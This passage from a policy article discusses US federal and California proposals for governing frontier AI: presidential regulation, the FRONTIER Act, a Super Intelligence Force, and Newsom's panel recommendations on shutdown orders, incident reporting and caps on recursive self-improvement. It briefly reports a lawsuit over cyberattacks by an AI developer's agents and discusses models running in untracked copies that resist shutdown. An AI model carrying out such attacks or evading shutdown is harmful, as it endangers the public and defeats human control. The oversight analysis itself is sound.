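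The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. Other developers can't learn from an informal settlement what they must do to avoid the same treatment, and a company could reasonably suspect that its relations with the White House mattered as much as its tests. The FRONTIER Act would address part of this criticism by requiring the government to publish a written finding.

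The administration has several reasons for avoiding a permanent regulator. It argues that too much regulation could help China overtake the United States, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Acting case by case also lets officials respond to one dangerous model without slowing the others. That aim is sensible when nobody knows what the next danger will be, but an emergency-order statute could achieve it too.

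On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The group's main task is to write a report within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Representative Trahan objected that the group had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Clayton, who once ran the SEC, expects governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models.

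The government already has a small group of AI testers, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A government will struggle to find experts if it excludes people who have worked for a leading developer. Hiring them freely would invite the suspicion that they favour their old employers, so rules that keep officials out of decisions about a recent employer would be a better compromise than a ban.

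### California's recommendations

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

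One proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown if an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer couldn't or wouldn't contain it (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order, after vetoing SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. The condition that the developer can't or won't act makes the power easier to defend against a charge of overreach, but also makes it a last resort. It would do little about a company that was merely rushing, because officials would have to wait until something had gone wrong.

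The panel's less dramatic recommendations might do more to curb reckless speed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, license auditors, and consider having officials assign them to developers. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. That demonstration is worth having before an emergency, because a developer can't fully carry out a shutdown order if it doesn't know where all the copies of its model are running.

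State officials are also using their existing powers. In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could undo part of California's plan. As introduced, its restrictions on state laws don't mention shutdown orders, and its limits on emergency action apply to federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to shut down a dangerous model but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to do so.

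Newsom has asked lawmakers to pass the proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office in early January. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and under the state constitution it normally can't act on a bill until the 31st day after introduction, unless three-quarters of the members agree or the governor calls a special session. If lawmakers miss his deadline, the bills will go to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
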